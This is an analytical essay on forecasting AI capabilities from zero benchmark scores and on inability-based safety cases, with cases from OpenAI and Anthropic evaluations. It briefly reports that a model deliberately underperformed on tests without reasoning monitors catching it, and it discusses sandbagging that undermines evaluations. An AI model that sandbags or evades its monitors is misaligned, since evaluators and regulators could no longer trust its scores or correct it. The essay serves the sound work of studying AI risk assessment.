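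His estimate is also for an algorithm that matches the brain in general, so it gives the same 10% for every task that people can do. For a single task, that is at best a lower bound, because a system much less capable than human-level AI might complete the task first, as happened with The Last Ones. No human brain has solved the open Erdős problems, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

Erdil expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has more data than people do and where the brain's algorithm has the smallest advantage. Evolution had a very long time to improve perception and movement, but little time to improve scientific reasoning. He therefore expects science to be more exposed to automation than one influential study suggested. That study treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a job was less exposed to language models.

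The historical cases in his article are less convincing than the argument about resources. He describes three predictions by economists.

- Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that computers would do well at tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. Deep learning then produced systems that perform many tasks without anyone understanding the rules they follow.
- Later in the decade, it became popular to describe AI as "prediction machines", which fitted the systems of the time but not the generative models that came next.
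- Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, AI could affect 20% of tasks, automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, and costs would fall by about 15% where it did. Erdil objects that this assumes language models will get better without learning to do new kinds of work.

Erdil picked these cases because he thinks they went wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Acemoglu's forecast isn't due until 2034. Erdil also gives no comparable record for forecasts based on resources. His most prominent example is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which nobody can score yet. Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would keep working as they did in 2013, which is a different mistake from fitting a curve to past performance.

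### The case for trends

The best argument for extrapolation is its record against human judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions). Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Their median forecast was clearly more accurate than their individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

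The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. This limits what the result implies for a pre-emergence task. A rule that predicts no change will correctly forecast a score of zero every month until a model succeeds, but it will miss that first success, which is what the minister asked about.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people at the turn of 2025, which included a benchmark with scores near zero. The best score on that benchmark, FrontierMath, was 2.0% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Many participants probably knew when they answered that OpenAI's o3 had been credited with 24%, so they were extending a trend that had already begun rather than forecasting from near zero. They did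 worse on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the score rose from 35% to 82% and the median forecast was 62%. Epoch AI read the reasons that some participants gave and concluded that one cause of the error was a failure to extrapolate the existing trend.

Erdil would accept most of this, since he recommends using trends once a model has some success. He objects to drawing a straight line through scores near zero, because it can put success decades or centuries away and benchmark scores don't rise in straight lines. He also points out that a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, did not include programming, mathematics or image generation. Nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating trends in the ones listed.

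While a model still scores zero on a task, forecasters do better to extrapolate a measure that is already improving, such as METR's time horizon, provided that measure has some proven connection to the task. Where no such measure exists, Erdil's argument is still a good reason not to treat a run of zeros as evidence that success is far away, though it is a weaker reason to think that success is near. Epoch AI notes that Erdil himself has argued publicly that human-level AI is probably decades off.

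### Counting years without success

Another way to forecast a first success is to treat each year of failure as a failed attempt. Laplace used this kind of reasoning to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on every day so far. For something that has failed every time, his rule gives the same estimate as the uniform prior did for repeated attempts, a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next attempt after *n* failures. Over the next *m* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

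*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. The field of AI began in 1956, so by 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. The rule gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, that somebody builds AGI in the following 16 years.

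Davidson rejects this answer, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the chance of success within the first ten years to 99%.

His alternative, the semi-informative prior, lets the forecaster choose four things: the chance of success on the first attempt, how quickly failures should reduce it, when to start counting, and what counts as an attempt. Under his preferred setting for the second, a forecaster who starts with a chance of 1/*N* per year gets

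*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

With *N* = 2, this is Laplace's rule. The table shows the chance of success within 16 years, at the start and after 64 failures.

| Chance in the first year | Within 16 years, at the outset | Within 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four failures should make someone who expected success at once much less confident, but they should barely affect someone who expected the work to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. But the forecast then comes almost entirely from the first column.

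Davidson fills in that column using reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. He lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that took scientific fields a median of 75 years to achieve. After adjusting for the fact that the list contains only successes, he gets a cautious estimate of 1/300 per year, compared with an optimistic one of 1/50. The rarity of inventions that transformed work and society suggests a figure below 1/130. Well-known mathematical conjectures, the class with the best data, are solved at a rate of about 1/170 per year, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and settles on about 1/300.

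That gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. If an attempt is instead defined as a certain percentage increase in total research effort, the central estimate is 8%, and if it is defined as a percentage increase in computing power, the estimate is 15%. These estimates are higher because both quantities were growing fast, so the period would include many attempts. Davidson combines these versions, allows some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at 8%. Other choices he considers plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

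### When early attempts had no chance

The usual objection to this method is that attempts at an invention do not share one constant chance of success. A thousand inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light for a century without producing one, since they had no source of electric current. When Edison tested thousands of materials for a filament, other people had already built bulbs that worked, though not cheaply or for long. A constant chance per attempt is a reasonable model of Edison's search, but not of the whole history of electric lighting. Edison could have learned nothing about his chances from the Greek failures.

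A model that cannot use a command line cannot complete The Last Ones, so its failure is no evidence about a model that can. An evaluator who counts the failures of every model since 2019 will therefore underestimate the chance of success. Davidson's framework can partly correct for this by starting the count later. If the first-year chance is 1/100 and counting begins in 2000 instead of 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 9% to 12%.

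Davidson agrees that a constant chance of success is unrealistic but argues that this assumption matters little. He compared his framework with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that model, success is very unlikely in the early years, but after a few decades, the two models' estimates of the next attempt's chance of success are within a factor of two of each other. The agreement depends on the forecaster having no idea how many steps remain. Davidson tried only a few such models and doesn't regard the argument as conclusive.

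For AI tasks, evaluators often have some idea of what remains. Suppose six successive models have failed at a network attack. Laplace's rule gives the next one a one-in-eight chance of succeeding, whether the sixth completed 16 of the 32 steps or none. Davidson deliberately leaves out this kind of evidence to find out what a forecaster should believe before looking at it. In 2021 he warned that this made his short-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. Systems have improved so much since that the omission may now make the forecasts too low.

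Further failure would also lower the probability of success in Davidson's forecast and raise it in Erdil's. Under Laplace's rule, another 16 years without AGI would reduce the chance of AGI in the next 16 years from 20% to 16%. On Erdil's assumptions, starting from 10²⁸, another thousandfold increase in computing without success would raise the chance for the next thousandfold increase from 18% to 21%, because fewer orders of magnitude would remain. Erdil assumes an upper limit by which the search must succeed, while Davidson's framework has none. A forecaster who isn't sure that such a limit exists can't tell from the record of failures alone whether to become more or less optimistic.

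### Experts and a benchmark that began at zero

Experts can consider partial progress, new methods and unpublished experience, which formulas ignore. LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming contest problems, provides a test of how well they do this when scores are close to zero.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models without external tools in the first half of 2025. All 20 scored 0.0% on the hard problems, which have a difficulty rating above 3,000. A contestant rated 3,000 would solve these problems less than half the time, and more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve them. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium problems, so the zeros did not reflect a general inability to program. Because people had solved hard problems of this kind, the hard set met the definition of a pre-emergence task.

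Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the best score on the hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has since scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. The institute says recent results suggest that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

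The verdict is fair for the question the experts answered, because the institute will count the 33% even if scores on later problem sets are lower. The score is less certain as a measure of ability. According to a reader's comment under the institute's article, the set contained only 15 hard problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had solved one each, so the experts were starting from about 7% rather than zero. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and if several such models were tested, the chance that at least one would do so is higher. Luck may therefore account for part of the jump, though probably not all of it.

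The underestimate fits a pattern. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks. These four errors are related, since anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have made all of them.

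Experts' past underestimates of AI progress don't guarantee that their next forecast will also be too low, so raising every forecast isn't a reliable correction. The same experts overestimated how much carbon dioxide companies would remove from the air. Their median forecast for 2024 was 60 times the amount captured. Forecasts about AI can also be too high. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, seven points above the actual result.

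Experts also disagree widely among themselves. A quarter of the superforecasters expected models to solve at least 60% of the hard programming problems by 2030, almost twice the median expert's forecast. An official who saw only the median would not know this. Relying on forecasters who have been right before may not help with distant questions, because in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had no consistent relation to their views on long-term risks.

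### Asking experts about risk

To make a safety decision, the minister needs to know how likely a criminal group is to succeed with the model's help, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Almost no direct data exist on this likelihood, so in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, ask experts to judge how it relates to benchmark scores.

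The researchers first break the risk from a type of attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They estimate each number for attackers who make little or no use of AI. For each number that AI could change, they then choose a relevant benchmark, rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each chosen task, they ask how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to succeed at this step if that task were the hardest the model could solve.

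The experts' answers form a curve from capability to risk, so evaluators can estimate a new model's risk from it without consulting the experts again. The method is useful for a model that scores zero on the hardest tasks, because the easier tasks it solves still place it on the curve. A model that solves none of the tasks falls below the curve's lowest point. The nearest estimate is the one for attackers without AI, but a zero on the benchmark doesn't prove that the model wouldn't help them.

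Murray and colleagues collect the answers with a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, and the organisers combine the revised answers. A computer simulation draws many values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk. Experts can spend up to a month of part-time work on one attack scenario.

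Two features of the question could make a model look safer than it is. Experts are told to assume that the model solves its hardest task more than nine times in ten. A model that solves a harder task one time in ten gets no credit for it, although a criminal could keep trying until it worked. The question also assumes that a model which can solve a difficult task can solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues choose benchmarks for which this seems reasonable, but a model's performance on contest problems can be uneven. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high an overall rating of 2,116, but its rating was only about 1,500 on interactive problems, in which a program has to exchange information with the grader.

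Murray and colleagues ran several checks on the estimates.

- *Planted errors.* They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a single reviewer, and noticing a wrong number is easier than producing a right one. The test also covered the estimates for attacks without AI, where there are past incidents to compare with.
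- *Simulated experts.* They had a language model answer the questions in the role of five different security specialists. Its estimates of risk rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defenders. They closely matched the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts.
- *Agreement between benchmarks.* They gave the simulated experts the results of the same AI models on two hacking benchmarks. The resulting estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

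All three test whether the answers are sensible and consistent, but none compares them with actual outcomes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. If the experts on a panel share a bias, multiplying their estimates compounds it. Suppose an attack has five steps and every expert underestimates the chance of success at each step by a fifth. The estimate for the whole attack will be about a third of the true value, and discussion among the experts won't reveal the error.

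Publishing predictions before the outcome is known would be a better check. Murray and colleagues suggest doing this for experiments that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. They also propose looking for predicted changes in records of real attacks. For example, one of their risk models predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI models have mastered a benchmark called BountyBench. But such a rise would be hard to attribute to any particular level of capability, because AI models and attacks are changing at the same time.

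The estimates also depend on accurate benchmark scores. If evaluators failed to get the best performance out of a model, or if the model deliberately underperformed, every risk estimate based on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues have not yet included this possibility in their risk model, but they expect that the probability of under-elicitation would influence the results more than any other number in it.

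## Claiming that a model cannot do something

Developers use zero results to argue that a model is safe to release. They may present the argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause the harm even if nobody restricted it.

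### The steps of the argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for hacking. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version, which adds premises about fine-tuning and what happens after release. The combined argument has five premises.

1. *Risk models.* Experts have identified the ways in which the model could cause the harm. Each risk model names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person without technical training who uses the model to find security flaws in a power grid.
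2. *Proxy tasks.* Testing the real attack would be dangerous, so evaluators choose safe tasks that stand in for its steps. A model that fails these tasks would also fail at the real steps.
3. *The result.* The model fails the proxy tasks.
4. *Elicitation.* The evaluators tried at least as hard as an attacker would. They fine-tuned the model on the tasks, and this would have revealed the capability if the model had it.
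5. *Duration.* The model will stay incapable for as long as it is deployed.

If all five are true, the model cannot cause the harm.

Nobody can list every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks that would still do serious damage. A model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. The model can score above zero as long as it stays below the level at which it would make a beginner as effective as a trained apprentice. Evaluators can find that level by giving beginners and apprentices the same tasks with only internet search to help them.

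How hard the evaluators must try depends on the attacker. A few good prompts may be enough to show what an amateur could get the model to do, but for a state, the evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little improvement. Even then, a state may be able to get more from the model by training it on a private collection of security flaws. Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a capability if the examples teach one way of doing the task and the model could have succeeded in another.

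The premise about duration can fail even if the evaluators make no mistakes. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that keeps training on its conversations after release. After hundreds of conversations with biology professors, it works out steps that it had not learned when it was tested.

Goemans and colleagues treat each premise as true or false, but they would like later versions to use probabilities. If five independent premises each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. If any premise is false, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show it.

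### An example with padlocks

Suppose an escape-room company wants to let visitors keep their phones but worries that an AI model would help beginners get out in ten minutes. It doesn't want to upload its own puzzles, so it takes 20 similar ciphers from a puzzle book. The staff try several prompts, fine-tune the model on solved ciphers and give it one attempt at each of the 20. The model solves none, and the company allows phones for the whole season.

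Each of the four explanations for a zero would affect this argument at a different point.

- *A faulty test* undermines the result. If the answer key has "THE RED DOOR" and the grading program rejects "The red door", the model may have solved all 20.
- *Under-elicitation* undermines the premise about effort. Perhaps the staff uploaded blurred photographs of the ciphers, while visitors will type them in.
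- *Rare success* undermines the step from "it failed" to "it cannot". A model that solves each cipher in 2% of attempts will fail all 20 about two times in three. But if six visitors each ask it ten times about one cipher, they have a 70% chance of getting the right answer at least once, and the padlock opens only for that one.
- *An absent capability* means that the zero is correct, but the argument can still fail. Visitors may not need to solve the ciphers if the model can tell from a photograph where designers usually hide the key. Or the developer may release an update in July that is good at ciphers.

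An audit or more attempts would help with the faulty test and the rare success, but would not reveal the hidden key or the July update, because both lie outside the test.

### Whether failure can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart object, as described in the opening section, that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper ones. If so, no amount of testing can complete an inability argument. They add that a model can learn from what it reads while it works. A model that narrowly fails every component of an attack may look safe but could learn what it lacks from a manual in its prompt.

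Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators only need to find the capabilities that an attacker could find. Evaluators have some advantages over attackers, since they may be able to fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, and that current evaluations very likely miss important threats. A model that acts on its own is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human tester has found.

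A model might also hide its capabilities. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately underperform in a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do so without the systems that monitor its reasoning catching it. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade them, so this is evidence that it can do so, not that it usually does. Still, evaluators can no longer assume that a model tried its best just because its transcript shows no sign of deliberate underperformance.

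The usual reply to the lower-bound objection is to leave a safety margin. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even those would need a very large improvement to succeed at the real one. GPT-2, for example, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe with any prompt or harness.

Testing only the dangerous task would be a poor way to establish such a margin. When Project Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo a better harness, the model's success rate rose from 5% to 71%, multiplying its odds of success by about 47. To be confident that a model would stay below 1% after a similar improvement, an evaluator would have to show that it now succeeds less than 0.022% of the time. That would take almost 14,000 failures in a row, so a few failures at a much easier task are more practical evidence.

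Failure at an easier task proves that a model cannot do the dangerous one only if the dangerous task includes the easier one as an unavoidable step. Otherwise, failure at the dangerous task is probable but not certain. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, reasoning models made mistakes when they listed the moves for eight disks, yet models of the same generation could write a program that solved fifteen. An evaluator who used the eight-disk puzzle as the easier task would have wrongly concluded that these models could not solve the fifteen-disk one.

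### Running out of failures

The reply also requires tasks that models still fail but that are easier than the harmful one. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks in METR's suite. It failed so few that the 95% range for its 50% time horizon extended to 60 hours, five times the central estimate.

Anthropic had the same trouble when Opus 4.6 reached the top of the automated tests that had ruled out a higher level of autonomy in earlier models. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that the process behind it "is breaking down". Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview also reached the top of many tests. According to *Section 2*, a third-party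 summary of that model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic therefore made judgement calls in concluding that catastrophic risks remained low.

Harder tests are expensive. Having two people each attempt 50 new tasks that take 32 hours each requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Models may also master the tasks before the test is ready. One forecast from early 2026 is that, if progress continues at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

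The argument behind that forecast is sound, though the forecast may be too pessimistic about narrow tests aimed at a single difficult step. Difficult new benchmarks don't fully answer the argument. Models still fail at most open Erdős problems, but breaking into a company's network is probably much easier than solving one, so a model could fail at all of them and still be dangerous. As models improve, more of their remaining failures are on tasks at least as hard as the harmful one, and these failures provide no safety margin.

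A developer can argue that a model lacks a capability without showing that it fails at specific tasks, by comparing it with a stronger model that also lacks the capability. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because it scored below the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, and Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold either. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it doesn't support any conclusion about the weaker model if the judgement about the stronger one was wrong.

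### Acting without an answer

When developers couldn't rule out that a model had a dangerous capability, they often treated the model as if it had one when releasing it. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave people a dangerous amount of help with weapons. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), it therefore released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards in its safety policy. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" risk in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in hacking in February 2026.

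The next level in OpenAI's policy is "Critical". A model reaches it in hacking if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, based on preliminary test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

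On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned Astra the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

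The assessment changed from "cannot rule out" to "can" in 25 days, after a set of successes settled the question. The precaution was right in this case, but we can't tell from one case how often such precautions turn out to be unnecessary. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### A threshold that Anthropic says its model has not crossed

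Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

In the summary of the system card, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. But in the detailed section, it says the question is difficult to answer with full confidence, and that it treats the model as having reached the threshold to be on the safe side. Anthropic concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold.

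Most of the published evidence for this comes from people who worked with the model.

- *Expert ratings.* Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median among biologists was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4.
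- *Observed weaknesses.* The model rarely had new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It made some errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who lacked the expertise to notice such errors carried them forward.
- *An attempt by non-specialists.* Anthropic's science fellows tried to plan a new weapon with the model's help. Reviewers rated the plans as only marginally feasible.

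Another exercise suggests the opposite. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Teams with a plant specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists. The best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. Defending a crop is a different task from designing a weapon, but both involve using a model in place of a specialist, which is what CB-2 concerns.

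Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but the panels are small. If one chemist in five would give the model a 4, there is about a 50% chance that no one on a panel of three would. Some of the weaknesses may come from how the model was tested. Most participants used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic says the poor judgement may be more pronounced in that version. In an automated test of RNA sequence design, the model could use one million tokens, compared with the 100 million that AISI allows for one attempt at The Last Ones. Anthropic has not disclosed any outside assessment of the unpublished evidence.

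The wording of the threshold also matters. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed CB-2 from assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saves experts a good deal of time might meet the old description but not the new one. A reader who compares two system cards should therefore check that both use the same threshold.

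Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5.1 the same extra restrictions on sensitive biology research as its predecessor, which provide some protection if the judgement about CB-2 is wrong.

### How much proof to ask for

No developer can prove inability beyond all doubt, so the minister needs a way to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues recommend accepting a lower probability for graver harms, as aviation authorities do. A simple calculation shows why. A precaution is worth its cost if

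*p* × *q* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model has the capability, *q* is the chance that someone would then use it to cause the harm, *e* is the share of the harm that the precaution prevents, *L* is the damage and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

How much evidence is needed to justify skipping a precaution depends on the possible damage. Suppose the precaution costs $10 million and prevents half the harm, and *q* is 10%. If the damage would be $10 billion, the precaution is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 2%. In the opening section's table, ten failures in a sound test left a 3% chance that the model could do the task, so they would not justify skipping the precaution. If the damage would be $100 million, the precaution isn't worthwhile even if the model certainly has the capability, so no test failures are needed to justify skipping it.

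For the most serious harms, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. A second reason to put it there is that the developer profits from the release and often chooses the tests. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly. Clymer and colleagues suggest that someone else should write a "risk case", the best argument that the model is dangerous, so that regulators can judge it alongside the developer's case.

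One objection is that precautions without evidence also do damage. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that protects computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this can affect long tasks and work unrelated to security, and that the task will stop for users who reach the model through their own software. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, so its filters will continue to block some harmless uses. If a precaution keeps a hospital's security team from using the best model to find flaws in its own systems, and a criminal finds them with another model, the precaution has made things worse.

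The objection is right about precautions justified only by the impossibility of proving that a model lacks a capability. By that standard, developers would have to restrict every model, even GPT-2. The objection is weaker when there are positive signs of danger, as there were with Astra in August. It also applies less to precautions that are less burdensome. Anthropic releases the same model in two forms and gives vetted users the one with fewer restrictions, which is much less burdensome than withholding the model from everyone. A developer can reasonably take steps like this when the probability of danger is too low to justify stopping a release.

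### Margins and retesting

The margin between what a model can do in a test and what would be dangerous has to cover everything that could improve its performance before the next test. If the developer keeps the weights, that mainly means better prompts, tools and harnesses, and falling prices that let attackers run more attempts. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further and nobody can recall the copies, so the margin has to be much wider. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to set their limits well below the level they fear and to stop development when a model reaches one, because there will be strong pressure to find reasons to dismiss the result.

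For future models, developers often rely on warning signs, meaning lesser abilities they expect to see before the dangerous one. Whether this works depends partly on timing. In the worst case, the warning sign appears just after a test, so the developer doesn't notice it until the next test and only then starts to prepare.

time between tests + time to prepare safeguards ≤ time between the warning sign and the danger

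About seven months passed between OpenAI's first "High" model in hacking and its first "Critical" one. A developer who tested every three months would have had at least four months to prepare. On The Last Ones, only about two months separated Opus 4.6's partial progress from Mythos Preview's complete attacks, so testing every three months might have missed the warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single advance could produce the warning sign and the danger together, in which case no testing schedule would give advance notice.

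Developers should therefore test every substantially improved model rather than test on a fixed schedule. They should do this before their own staff use the model widely, since a powerful model can cause harm inside the company. They should also retest a model already in use when someone publishes a much better harness or monitoring reveals a new kind of attack. Clymer and colleagues would approve a model only for a fixed period, after which the developer has to make the case again.

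Goemans and colleagues ask for a written plan for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline quickly. They admit that the harm may come faster than the response, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. These plans are more credible if the developer states in advance which results would trigger them. Retests should also include the old, easier tasks. If a model used to fail those and now sometimes succeeds, its safety margin has shrunk, even if it still scores zero on the dangerous task.
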